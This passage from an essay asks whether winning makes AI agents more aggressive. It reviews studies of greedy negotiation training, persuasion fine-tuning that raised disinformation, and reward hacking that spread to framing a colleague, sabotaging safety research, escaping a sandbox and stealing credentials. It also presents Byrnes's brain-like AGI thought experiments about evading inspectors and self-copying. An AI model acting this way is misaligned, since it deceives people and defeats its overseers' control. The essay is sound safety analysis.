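The greedy models had not trained with the cooperative ones, so their greed carried over to unfamiliar opponents. Against those opponents, greed earned only slightly more than cooperation would have. The difference was much larger against another greedy model, where greed earned 27.5 points and cooperation earned 17.5. This is not a winner effect, because nobody gave wins to randomly chosen copies of a model.

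What a model learned also depended on what its opponent would accept. When Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, the small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. The larger model, running with little reasoning, accepted this.

To prevent greedy play, the researchers adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. It changes how strongly training reinforces each action:

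```
weight = own advantage
         + b × (own earlier advantages, discounted)
             × (rival's advantage now)
```

An advantage is how much better an action turned out than the baseline, and b sets the strength of the added term. Training strengthens actions that help the rival if the agent has recently done better than expected, and weakens them if it has done worse. Success therefore makes the agent more generous, which is almost the reverse of a winner effect.

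Models trained this way averaged 41.6 points with each other in Trust-and-Split and lost narrowly to greedy models, 26.2 to 30.0. A standard learner that trained against a fixed copy of one of these models learned to cooperate, because greedy play no longer gave it an advantage. Two of the method's eight training runs still ended in greedy play, compared with all of the runs without the added term.

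*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) studied games in which players have hidden roles and try to influence one another's votes. Training on the final result alone did not reliably make models better at these games. A single result at the end of a long conversation gives little information about which remarks helped, so this is another case of the credit assignment problem. The models improved further when training also rewarded them for reading and influencing other players.

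### Training to win an audience

Models can also compete for customers, voters or attention. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pairs of sales pitches for real products. Another language model played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained each small model to reproduce the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. They did the same with campaign statements and social media posts about the news.

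This method, rejection fine-tuning, is a crude form of reinforcement. It trains the model to imitate every winning message equally, however expected the win was, and discards the losing ones. The table shows how often an automated judge found each kind of misconduct before and after training.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
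| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour online | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The best-known figure is a 189% rise in social media disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. It comes from a second training method that also taught the model to predict the audience's thoughts. Llama's disinformation on social media fell under both methods.

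The results don't clearly show that misconduct won the contests. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.1% of the time, yet it misrepresented products about 50% more often. Llama won 56.3% of its sales contests but misrepresented products only 6% more often. The abstract pairs Llama's sales gain with a 14% rise in misrepresentation, but that figure comes from the other training method. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change could have come from training a model on its own writing, whether or not that writing had won. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would test this.

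The people harmed here are also customers and voters, not the rival writer. Misleading them to beat a rival resembles success-reinforced aggression, but it isn't an attack on the rival.

### Does rewarded cheating spread?

Rewarding some language models for one kind of misconduct leads them to engage in other kinds, a broader carry-over than a winner effect. Most of the evidence comes from studies of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing it as intended.

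Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests contained errors. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran, and its prompt described ways to do this. As a control, they trained other copies on a version without the loopholes. They then tested the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model is an assistant at a trading firm and will gain influence if one more human portfolio manager is caught breaking the rules. It can fabricate a violation.

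Misconduct in these tests rose as the models learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where they never learned to cheat. Framing a colleague is a way to exclude a rival, so in this case rewarding models for cheating on a test may have taught them a form of aggression that training never rewarded. Jose and Stastny were following up a 2025 experiment at the AI company Anthropic. They report that models in that experiment that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research.

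By the end of training, the models cheated on nearly every problem. All attempts then earned about the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stopped. In one set of runs, misconduct reportedly stayed level from then on. An actor-critic learner whose critic predicts every win also stops learning, so it keeps its habits.

The spread also depended on how the prompt described cheating. Copies trained with an added instruction that cheating was acceptable in this case also learned to cheat, but they later behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. Jose and Stastny think that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad conduct in general, and that the instruction keeps this association from influencing training.

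They tried to break the association in advance by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as useful. The model then described cheating more favourably, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

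Other teams have found that misconduct spreads less. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. One small model framed its colleague in 65% of tests after one training run and 39% after another. Most other kinds of misconduct stayed rare, and in one version of the experiment, the largest model behaved better after training.

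In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used a wider range of programming tasks and let two large models discover the loopholes for themselves. The models then cheated in some unfamiliar tasks, including a chess test, but showed almost no broader misconduct. Telling one of them during training that cheating was evil didn't change this. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition, though they can't rule out that their training was too weak.

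The most serious attacks are reported in *training a misaligned reward seeker*, in which Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large Anthropic model to cheat on a much larger scale, using 80 environments that they knew contained loopholes. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model escaped its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it did so after describing the target as real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model still appeared well behaved when no grader was in view and misconduct would not earn a high reward.

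This pattern looks like a learned way of getting reward that the model applies to new victims. If the model were generally ready to attack, it should also have done so in the tests without a grader.

### How this differs from generalising to a new opponent

Leimar's simulated animals and these language models both change their behaviour in situations where training has not rewarded the change. In the animals, the same act carries over to new situations, and each animal's generalisation factor sets how much. In the language models, ending a program early and framing a colleague are different acts, which seem to be connected by their meaning, learned from text.

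In the experiment by Jose and Stastny, adding one instruction nearly eliminated the carry-over, although the models still earned their rewards by cheating. The amount of carry-over is therefore not a fixed property of the model. The cheating also didn't involve beating an opponent, and the tests measured how badly the models behaved afterwards, not whether they became more likely to win a contest.

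### Scarcity without training

A model can also attack without further training when its prompt describes scarcity. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested language models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a simulation of agents competing for food. Agents lost energy at every step and died when it ran out. They could share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

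In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among those that never attacked.

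When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Every rate in the experiment is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the sentence and in one with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

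These agents remembered only the last three steps, and their weights never changed. They were ready to attack from the start, unlike the agents in Gathering.

The wording of a prompt can make models more or less combative. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) told four leading models that their debate was a zero-sum game and that the platform would remove the loser. On persuasive essays, their average score for boasting, insults and similar behaviour rose from 0.27 to 1.18. Comments from a neutral judge after each round lowered the score to 0.71.

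In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) told models that they would play many rounds of a game that was not zero-sum. The models tended to cooperate, even though each could have gained by acting selfishly. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites one simulation in which survival pressure distorted debates and another in which it led to more cooperative societies.

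### Do earlier wins in the prompt matter?

A slot machine can be used to test how a fixed model responds to winning, because wins depend on luck. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each and a machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so players lost a tenth of each bet on average. When models could choose their stakes, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 28% after a win and 58% after a loss.

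The rise after a win is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted every fall in the share of the balance bet as zero. A model that ignored the results and flipped a coin each round to bet either 10% or 20% would show an average rise of 25%. The larger rise after losses is more informative, but part of it is automatic. A player who loses $10 out of $100 and bets $10 again has gone from betting 10% of the balance to 11%.

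If these models are responding to results, they seem to take more risk after losing than after winning. This is the opposite of what we would expect from winner and loser effects, but the gambling machine is not a rival, and a gambler who has lost money has a reason to try to win it back.

Ma and colleagues came closer to assigning wins in a contest. After each debate, they told every model once that it had won and once that it had lost, regardless of the actual result. In the questionnaires that followed, Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised its opponents 60% of the time when told it had won and 4% when told it had lost. The other three models praised their opponents over 90% of the time in both cases. The experiment ended with the questionnaire, so it doesn't show whether a win would have changed how any model debated a new opponent.

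No published experiment appears to have tested language models with forced wins. Researchers could do this without training by writing a history of wins into some prompts and defeats into others, then starting a contest with a new opponent. They could also train randomly chosen copies of a model by rewarding them for rigged wins, then remove all mention of those contests before the test. Only an effect in this second experiment would count as reinforcement, because the first leaves the model unchanged.

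### Are the models imitating human stories?

People have written many stories in which starving characters turn on each other, so a model that attacks in a simulated famine may be continuing a familiar plot. Masumori and Ikegami also trace the behaviour to patterns of survival in human writing. Their extra sentence called the scene a game but did not change how much energy an attack would bring, so its effect, if it holds up in more trials, supports this explanation.

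Lee and colleagues added to the prompt an example of a gambler who kept raising the stakes, and this increased the bankruptcy rate in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. Because the experiment tests only whether models copy an example in the prompt, it doesn't rule out that they are imitating patterns from their original training.

Imitation of human writing is a poor explanation for the models' greed in Trust-and-Split. Qwen, Llama and Gemma had learned from human text before the experiment, but they became reliably greedy only after training rewarded them for their own points. Small neural networks that were never trained on human writing also learn to defect when they are rewarded this way. Human writing may matter more for which other situations a rewarded habit spreads to, since a model has to connect cheating on a programming test with framing a colleague before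 one can lead to the other.

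## Would a brain-like AGI compound what winning taught it?

Unlike a language model, a brain-like AGI would learn from scratch and largely from its own experience, using learning and reward algorithms similar to the human brain's. Nobody has built one, so claims about how winning would change it are inferences from evidence about animals, people and simpler programs.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has developed a detailed account of how a brain-like AGI might work. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he supposes that someone has already discovered how the brain produces intelligence, and asks what reward function the programmers should write. His account helps in working out whether a win would compound, though it doesn't address winner effects directly. A win compounds if it leads the AGI into more contests and winning those pushes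 it further in the same direction.

### Byrnes's model of the brain

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, learns everything it knows during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify. These include the brain's reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good without learning.

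Byrnes describes the whole system as model-based actor-critic learning. The actor-critic learners in Leimar's simulations could not foresee the results of an action and only became more or less likely to repeat it. A model-based learner also has a world model, which it uses to predict the result of a plan. Its critic then rates the predicted result, so the learner can reject a bad plan without trying it.

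The critic's ratings come from learned values, which can conflict with the reward function. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking the drug would produce a large reward, but their learned values count against it, so they never take it and the reward never changes those values. Some people with an addiction take medicine that stops the drug from being rewarding. An AGI could likewise keep acting on what it learned from early wins if its values steered it away from experiences that would correct those values.

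Byrnes considers the reward function the most important thing for designers to get right. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he points out that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, would have become superb at losing if its programmers had changed a tiny part of the code to reward defeats and penalise wins.

He is very confident in the division between learning and steering, but describes his proposals about particular social instincts as new and speculative. He also acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently.

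### Why status can't be an innate goal

People often seem to want status for its own sake, so a machine modelled on the brain might want it too. Byrnes thinks status is too abstract for genes to specify as a goal. For example, if Jun tells someone that Xiu finds them cute, the listener's cortex represents this news as a pattern of activity learned during life. Genes can't connect that pattern to a reward because it isn't determined in advance. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

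In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes applies similar reasoning to leading, which he defines as getting one's own way when two people want different things. Leading helps with almost any goal, so people who can plan will usually want to lead even without an innate drive to do so. He thinks two innate drives also contribute, one to feel liked or admired and one to feel feared, because both tend to put a person in a position to lead. He compares this to staying away from cliffs, which people do both because they know a fall would hurt and because they have an innate fear of heights.

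The drive to feel liked faces the same grounding problem, and Byrnes's solution begins with signals that genes can specify. Simple detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and eye contact. When one detects a person, the observer's attention shifts away from their own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is therefore probably an estimate of what the other person feels. Circuits that have learned to recognise the observer's own pleasure and displeasure then turn this estimate into a signal that the hypothalamus can use.

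Another person's pleasure is rewarding if the brain has classed them as a friend, and their displeasure is rewarding if it has classed them as an enemy. The reward is larger when the encounter feels important.

This circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and that person is usually thinking about the observer then. The observer therefore gets most of the reward when friends feel good while thinking about the observer. This amounts to a drive to be liked, even though the circuit has no representation of admiration. Byrnes now uses four names for the rewards that the circuit produces.

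| | Friend | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Their feelings in general | Sympathy Reward, for their pleasure | Schadenfreude Reward, for their suffering |
| Their feelings about the observer | Approval Reward, for their approval | Provocation Reward, for their displeasure |

Provocation Reward makes a person want to pick fights, so it is the one most directly relevant to aggression.

There is little direct evidence for this circuit. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats freed other rats from a restraint only if they felt friendly towards the trapped rat. This fits his proposal, but he notes that a simpler mechanism could explain it, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. He found no clear evidence either way on whether rats will make an effort to hurt rats they dislike.

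### A stronger habit of attacking

Suppose an AGI schedules ships for a freight company and gets a reward of 1 whenever a cargo arrives on time. A rival company wants the same berth as one of its ships, so the AGI reserves every crane in the port, and the fees reduce its reward by 0.3. The rival gives up and the cargo arrives on time, so the AGI's net reward is 0.7. Reserving cranes it doesn't need counts as aggression because it excludes a rival.

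This win could most directly increase aggression by strengthening a habit, making the AGI more likely to reserve all the cranes the next time it competes for a berth. In an agent that thinks before acting, the habit might be thinking of this plan first.

For the habit to grow, the AGI has to credit its success to reserving the cranes rather than to something else, such as asking for the berth early. It also has to apply the lesson to other rivals. And it has to leave alternatives such as offering to share the cranes largely untested, or it may discover that they work just as well. The habit then compounds because each attack gives the AGI another win to learn from, though it learns less from each win as it comes to expect them.

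This route has the most experimental support, since simple reinforcement learners learn to attack when attacks bring rewards. But those learners couldn't plan, and a planner might notice that an attack was unnecessary before carrying it out.

### Valuing a rival's retreat

Through bootstrapping, the AGI's critic will also come to assign value to a rival's withdrawal. If a cargo arrives two steps later and the discount factor is 0.9, the withdrawal is worth 0.81 times the cargo's reward. The AGI might then start driving rivals away from ports with spare berths, even though this gains it nothing.

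Ordinary learning should correct this. If each retreat that brings no reward lowers the critic's estimate by a fifth, the estimate falls from 0.81 to 0.41 after three such retreats and to 0.09 after ten. The AGI will keep valuing retreats only if they bring reward often enough or if something interferes with the learning.

Designers might interfere with this learning for good reasons. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes explains that continued learning can fit an AGI's desires too closely to its reward function, including the function's mistakes. An AGI rewarded for positive feedback from people might eventually force them to give it. Designers could stop updating the AGI's desires at some point, although Byrnes thinks stopping all updates at a fixed time would be too crude. Pausing would also make the AGI's desires depend on what it happened to experience first. If designers paused learning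 just after the shipping AGI had a run of wins, they might preserve the value it placed on seeing rivals retreat.

Corrections can also come too late. The reward function changes the AGI's values only after the AGI has carried out a plan, and by then the AGI may have put a rival out of business for no benefit.

### Choosing contests it can win

An AGI with a world model can predict which rivals it would probably beat and challenge only those. Suppose it could compete with ten rivals, and its chances of beating them are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. A win is worth 1, a defeat −1, and leaving a rival alone 0. If the AGI challenges all ten, it will on average win half the contests and gain nothing. If it challenges only the five it will probably beat, it will on average win 75% of the contests and gain 2.5.

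The AGI has a better record in the second case but is no better at competing. A forced-win test would not detect this change, because the experimenter chooses the second opponent. An AGI could therefore win more and more often without showing a winner effect in the narrow sense.

An early win can also affect which contests the AGI enters. Suppose a lucky success makes it think it has a 55% chance of beating the rival it would actually beat 45% of the time. It becomes more aggressive, challenging six rivals instead of five, but its win rate falls to 70% and its expected gain falls slightly, to 2.4. This kind of overconfidence should disappear with experience, because the AGI will lose to that rival more often than it expects.

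The change is more likely to last if winning actually improves the AGI's chances in later contests. The freight company might use its profits to buy faster ships, and the AGI might learn which rivals give up easily. A good planner would then be right to start more contests, even if it didn't enjoy winning, because getting its own way helps it deliver cargo, as it would help with almost any other goal. But this holds only if the gains from the contests outweigh the losses, including those from possible retaliation or punishment, and cooperation isn't more profitable.

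### A reward for winning itself

Byrnes suggests in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that people may have an innate drive to feel feared, which he also calls a drive to receive submission. A circuit like the one for sympathy would detect when another person seems frightened or submissive and produce a reward. The drive makes evolutionary sense because an animal whose rivals submit gets first choice of food and mates without fighting.

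If programmers copied this drive into the shipping AGI, a win could be rewarding even when the AGI had no use for the berth. Reserving the cranes would still reduce its reward by 0.3, but if the rival manager's submission added 0.5, the AGI would gain 0.2 overall. It would then have a reason to start contests for berths it didn't need.

This reason would remain after repeated wins. The prediction errors would shrink as the AGI came to expect the manager's submission, but the reward would still arrive each time, so a planner would still choose the contest. However, the AGI would get this reward only if its rival showed signs of fear or submission and the AGI could recognise them. If the rival company used a simple program that gave up the berth without upsetting anyone, the AGI would get the berth but not this reward.

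A drive to feel admired would make fewer aggressive wins rewarding. *Two Ways to the Top* (2013) found that people gained influence in groups through either dominance or prestige, but only those who used prestige were well liked. An AGI that wanted its rivals to like it would therefore have a reason not to bully them.

The result could be different if the AGI cared more about its own company's opinion. If its managers praised it for beating a competitor, Approval Reward would reinforce aggression. Byrnes also thinks people get a weaker form of this reward, perhaps thousands of times a day, by imagining how they would look to people they admire. An AGI with the same tendency could enjoy a victory again whenever it imagined the victory impressing someone.

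Pride can also develop from other pleasures. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a man called Bob who finds wine exciting, so he comes to admire people who know a lot about it and then takes pride in being a connoisseur himself. Byrnes hopes that an AGI that dislikes being confused could come to take pride in honesty in a similar way. But if an AGI found winning rewarding, the same process could lead it to admire ruthless competitors and take pride in being one.

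Moving the shipping AGI to new ports could help a researcher distinguish the four routes. For each route, the table shows what the AGI might do if that route alone were responsible for its attacks.

| Cause of the attacks | Human rival, plenty of berths | Rival program, too few berths |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Attacks at first, then less as the fees add up | Attacks |
| Valuing retreats | Attacks until retreats lose their value | Attacks |
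| Planning | Doesn't attack | Attacks if it expects to gain |
| Reward for submission | Keeps attacking | Has no extra reason to attack |

### Can a rewarded tendency sustain itself?

Shard theory suggests that these routes could strengthen one another. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 to explain how people acquire values. According to the theory, rewards strengthen the patterns of thought that led to them, without necessarily making the learner want reward itself. These patterns develop into "shards", learned tendencies that influence decisions in situations like the ones where they formed. Because shards influence plans as well as immediate actions, they can lead the learner into situations that strengthen them further.

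Suppose the shipping AGI must choose between two equally profitable contracts, one at a crowded port and one at a quiet port. A tendency to shut out rivals could lead it to choose the crowded port, because the plans that come to mind most easily all work there. If the AGI competes for ten berths a month at the crowded port and two at the quiet one, it will have five times as many chances to win by attacking. The tendency could therefore grow even if the AGI were no more likely to attack in any given contest.

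Restraint could sustain itself in the same way. People who avoid addictive drugs are protecting their current values from a reward that would change them. An AGI that valued fair dealing might turn down the contract at the crowded port because it foresaw that winning there would make it ruthless. Shard theory therefore gives a reason to expect early experience to matter, but no reason to expect aggression to prevail over other tendencies. Drug avoidance shows that people sometimes control what they will learn to want, but it isn't evidence of whether aggressive tendencies sustain themselves.

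### Would a better planner attack less?

A capable planner should avoid many of the mistakes simpler learners make. It can tell a crowded port from a quiet one and a weak rival from a strong one, and work out that a rival was about to leave anyway. If the shipping AGI had learned a habit of reserving cranes, planning could stop it from doing so where there was nothing to gain. Wins it fully expected would also do little to strengthen the habit.

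But the planner relies on learned values, which may be wrong, and even with accurate values it will still attack when attacking is advantageous. Byrnes describes an AGI in training that sometimes breaks rules without getting caught, starting with small violations that it could plausibly deny. These are rewarded, so it learns that breaking rules undetected is generally a good idea, and eventually it may copy itself to other computers and start gathering resources and power. This is a thought experiment, but in language models, rewarded misconduct has sometimes spread to new situations.

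Penalties don't fully solve the problem, because a reward function can respond only to what it detects. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose the port penalizes the shipping AGI 2 points whenever it discovers that the AGI has reserved cranes it doesn't need. The AGI gains 0.7 points from each successful attack, so the penalty deters it only if the chance of discovery is above 35%. As the AGI gets better at judging when inspectors are watching, it will find more opportunities to attack without being caught.

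One reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested making AGIs averse to risk, so that they would prefer safe cooperation to a dangerous rebellion. In the proposed formula, each extra unit of wealth adds less to utility than the one before:

```
utility = 1 − e^(−a × wealth)
```

The number a sets how strongly the AGI dislikes risk. If a is 1, an AGI that stands to gain or lose 1 point will enter a contest only if its chance of winning is above 73%. Of the ten rivals in the earlier example, it would challenge only the three weakest, and it would win 85% of those contests. Risk aversion would make the AGI less aggressive overall, but it would still attack the rivals least able to resist.

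### Leaving out the drive to dominate

Unlike animals' drives, which evolved, an AGI's would be chosen by programmers. Byrnes thinks they can and should leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. One way would be to permanently set the signal that separates friends from enemies to "friend". He also doubts anyone would want an AGI with human bloodlust or status-seeking. Without a reward for submission, the shipping AGI would have no reason to fight over berths it didn't need, unless its habits or values contained mistakes.

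Leaving out all social instincts would be simpler, but it would also leave out compassion. The AGI could then drive a rival out of business whenever that helped with deliveries, since nothing in its reward function would penalize the harm. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that unless researchers invent new techniques, a superintelligent AI will lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefits, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies. The post is a conversation with an imaginary optimist, who objects that neither humans nor today's language models behave like this.

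An AGI that cared about nobody might be as ready to attack before its first contest as after its hundredth, so winning would not necessarily make it more aggressive. Removing the social drives could therefore weaken one cause of compounding while making the AGI more dangerous from the start.

Removing only the hostile drives might be difficult. In Byrnes's model, a brain recognises other people's feelings using circuits trained on its own feelings. An AGI that had never felt spite might therefore fail to recognise it in others. Byrnes has suggested that designers may need to include such emotions at very low levels, or only during training. But an AGI would form many of its values during training, so even a temporary pleasure in beating enemies could have a lasting effect.

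### Would sympathy and pride hold it back?

Sympathy could change the shipping AGI's decision. If Sympathy Reward subtracted 0.8 for the rival manager's distress, taking the berth would leave the AGI with −0.1 instead of 0.7. It would then do better to leave the cranes alone, even if nobody could catch it.

In people, however, contests may weaken this restraint. Byrnes suggests that the brain may shift someone towards "enemy" if thinking about them is unpleasant. A rival that kept taking the AGI's berths might therefore become an enemy, and the manager's distress would then add 0.8 to the AGI's reward. The same attack would give the AGI a reward of 1.5, more than twice what it would get without any social drives. Contests could thus create enemies, making further contests more rewarding and creating still more enemies. Fixing the signal at "friend" would prevent this spiral.

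The AGI could still learn to ignore the manager. Byrnes argues that people constantly decide, mostly without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and tend to do whichever feels better. Thinking about the manager lowers the AGI's reward by 0.8, so its learning rule would favour thinking about cranes and timetables instead. An AGI that had won many contests might then feel little sympathy for its rivals because it had learned not to consider how they felt.

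Making sympathy stronger also has risks. Byrnes worries that an AGI driven mainly by Sympathy Reward would try to maximise pleasure by any means, such as keeping everyone on drugs against their will. He thinks some intermediate strength should avoid this, but nobody knows what it is.

Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would help by making the AGI proud to behave well. The AGI would feel this pride while thinking about what it was doing, so unlike a fine, it wouldn't depend on inspectors. As an example of restraint without inspectors, he imagines a button that would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens and give his spouse a small bubble tea. He wouldn't press it, even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens suffering would be unpleasant. He suggests that people learn compassion when others are present and largely stop updating it when others are absent, so harming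 people they can't see doesn't make them unlearn it.

It's unclear whether such restraint would survive a long run of victories. Byrnes presents both sides as a dialogue in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The pessimist argues that people behave well partly because they might get caught, and that a powerful enough AGI wouldn't have that worry. If it still wanted to be admired, it could brainwash people into admiring it. The optimist replies that people can take pride in honesty even when nobody would mind a lie, and that Lee Kuan Yew governed Singapore for decades without losing his sanity or humility.

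Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AGI acquires them in the right way. Introspection and one politician's career are weak evidence for this. He would probably agree, since he describes many of the ideas as new and in need of scrutiny. He also expects an AGI that learns from people's reactions to find it easier to seem honest than to be honest. An AGI that learned fair dealing this way might only learn to look fair, and after enough wins, many of the rivals with reason to complain would have left the port.
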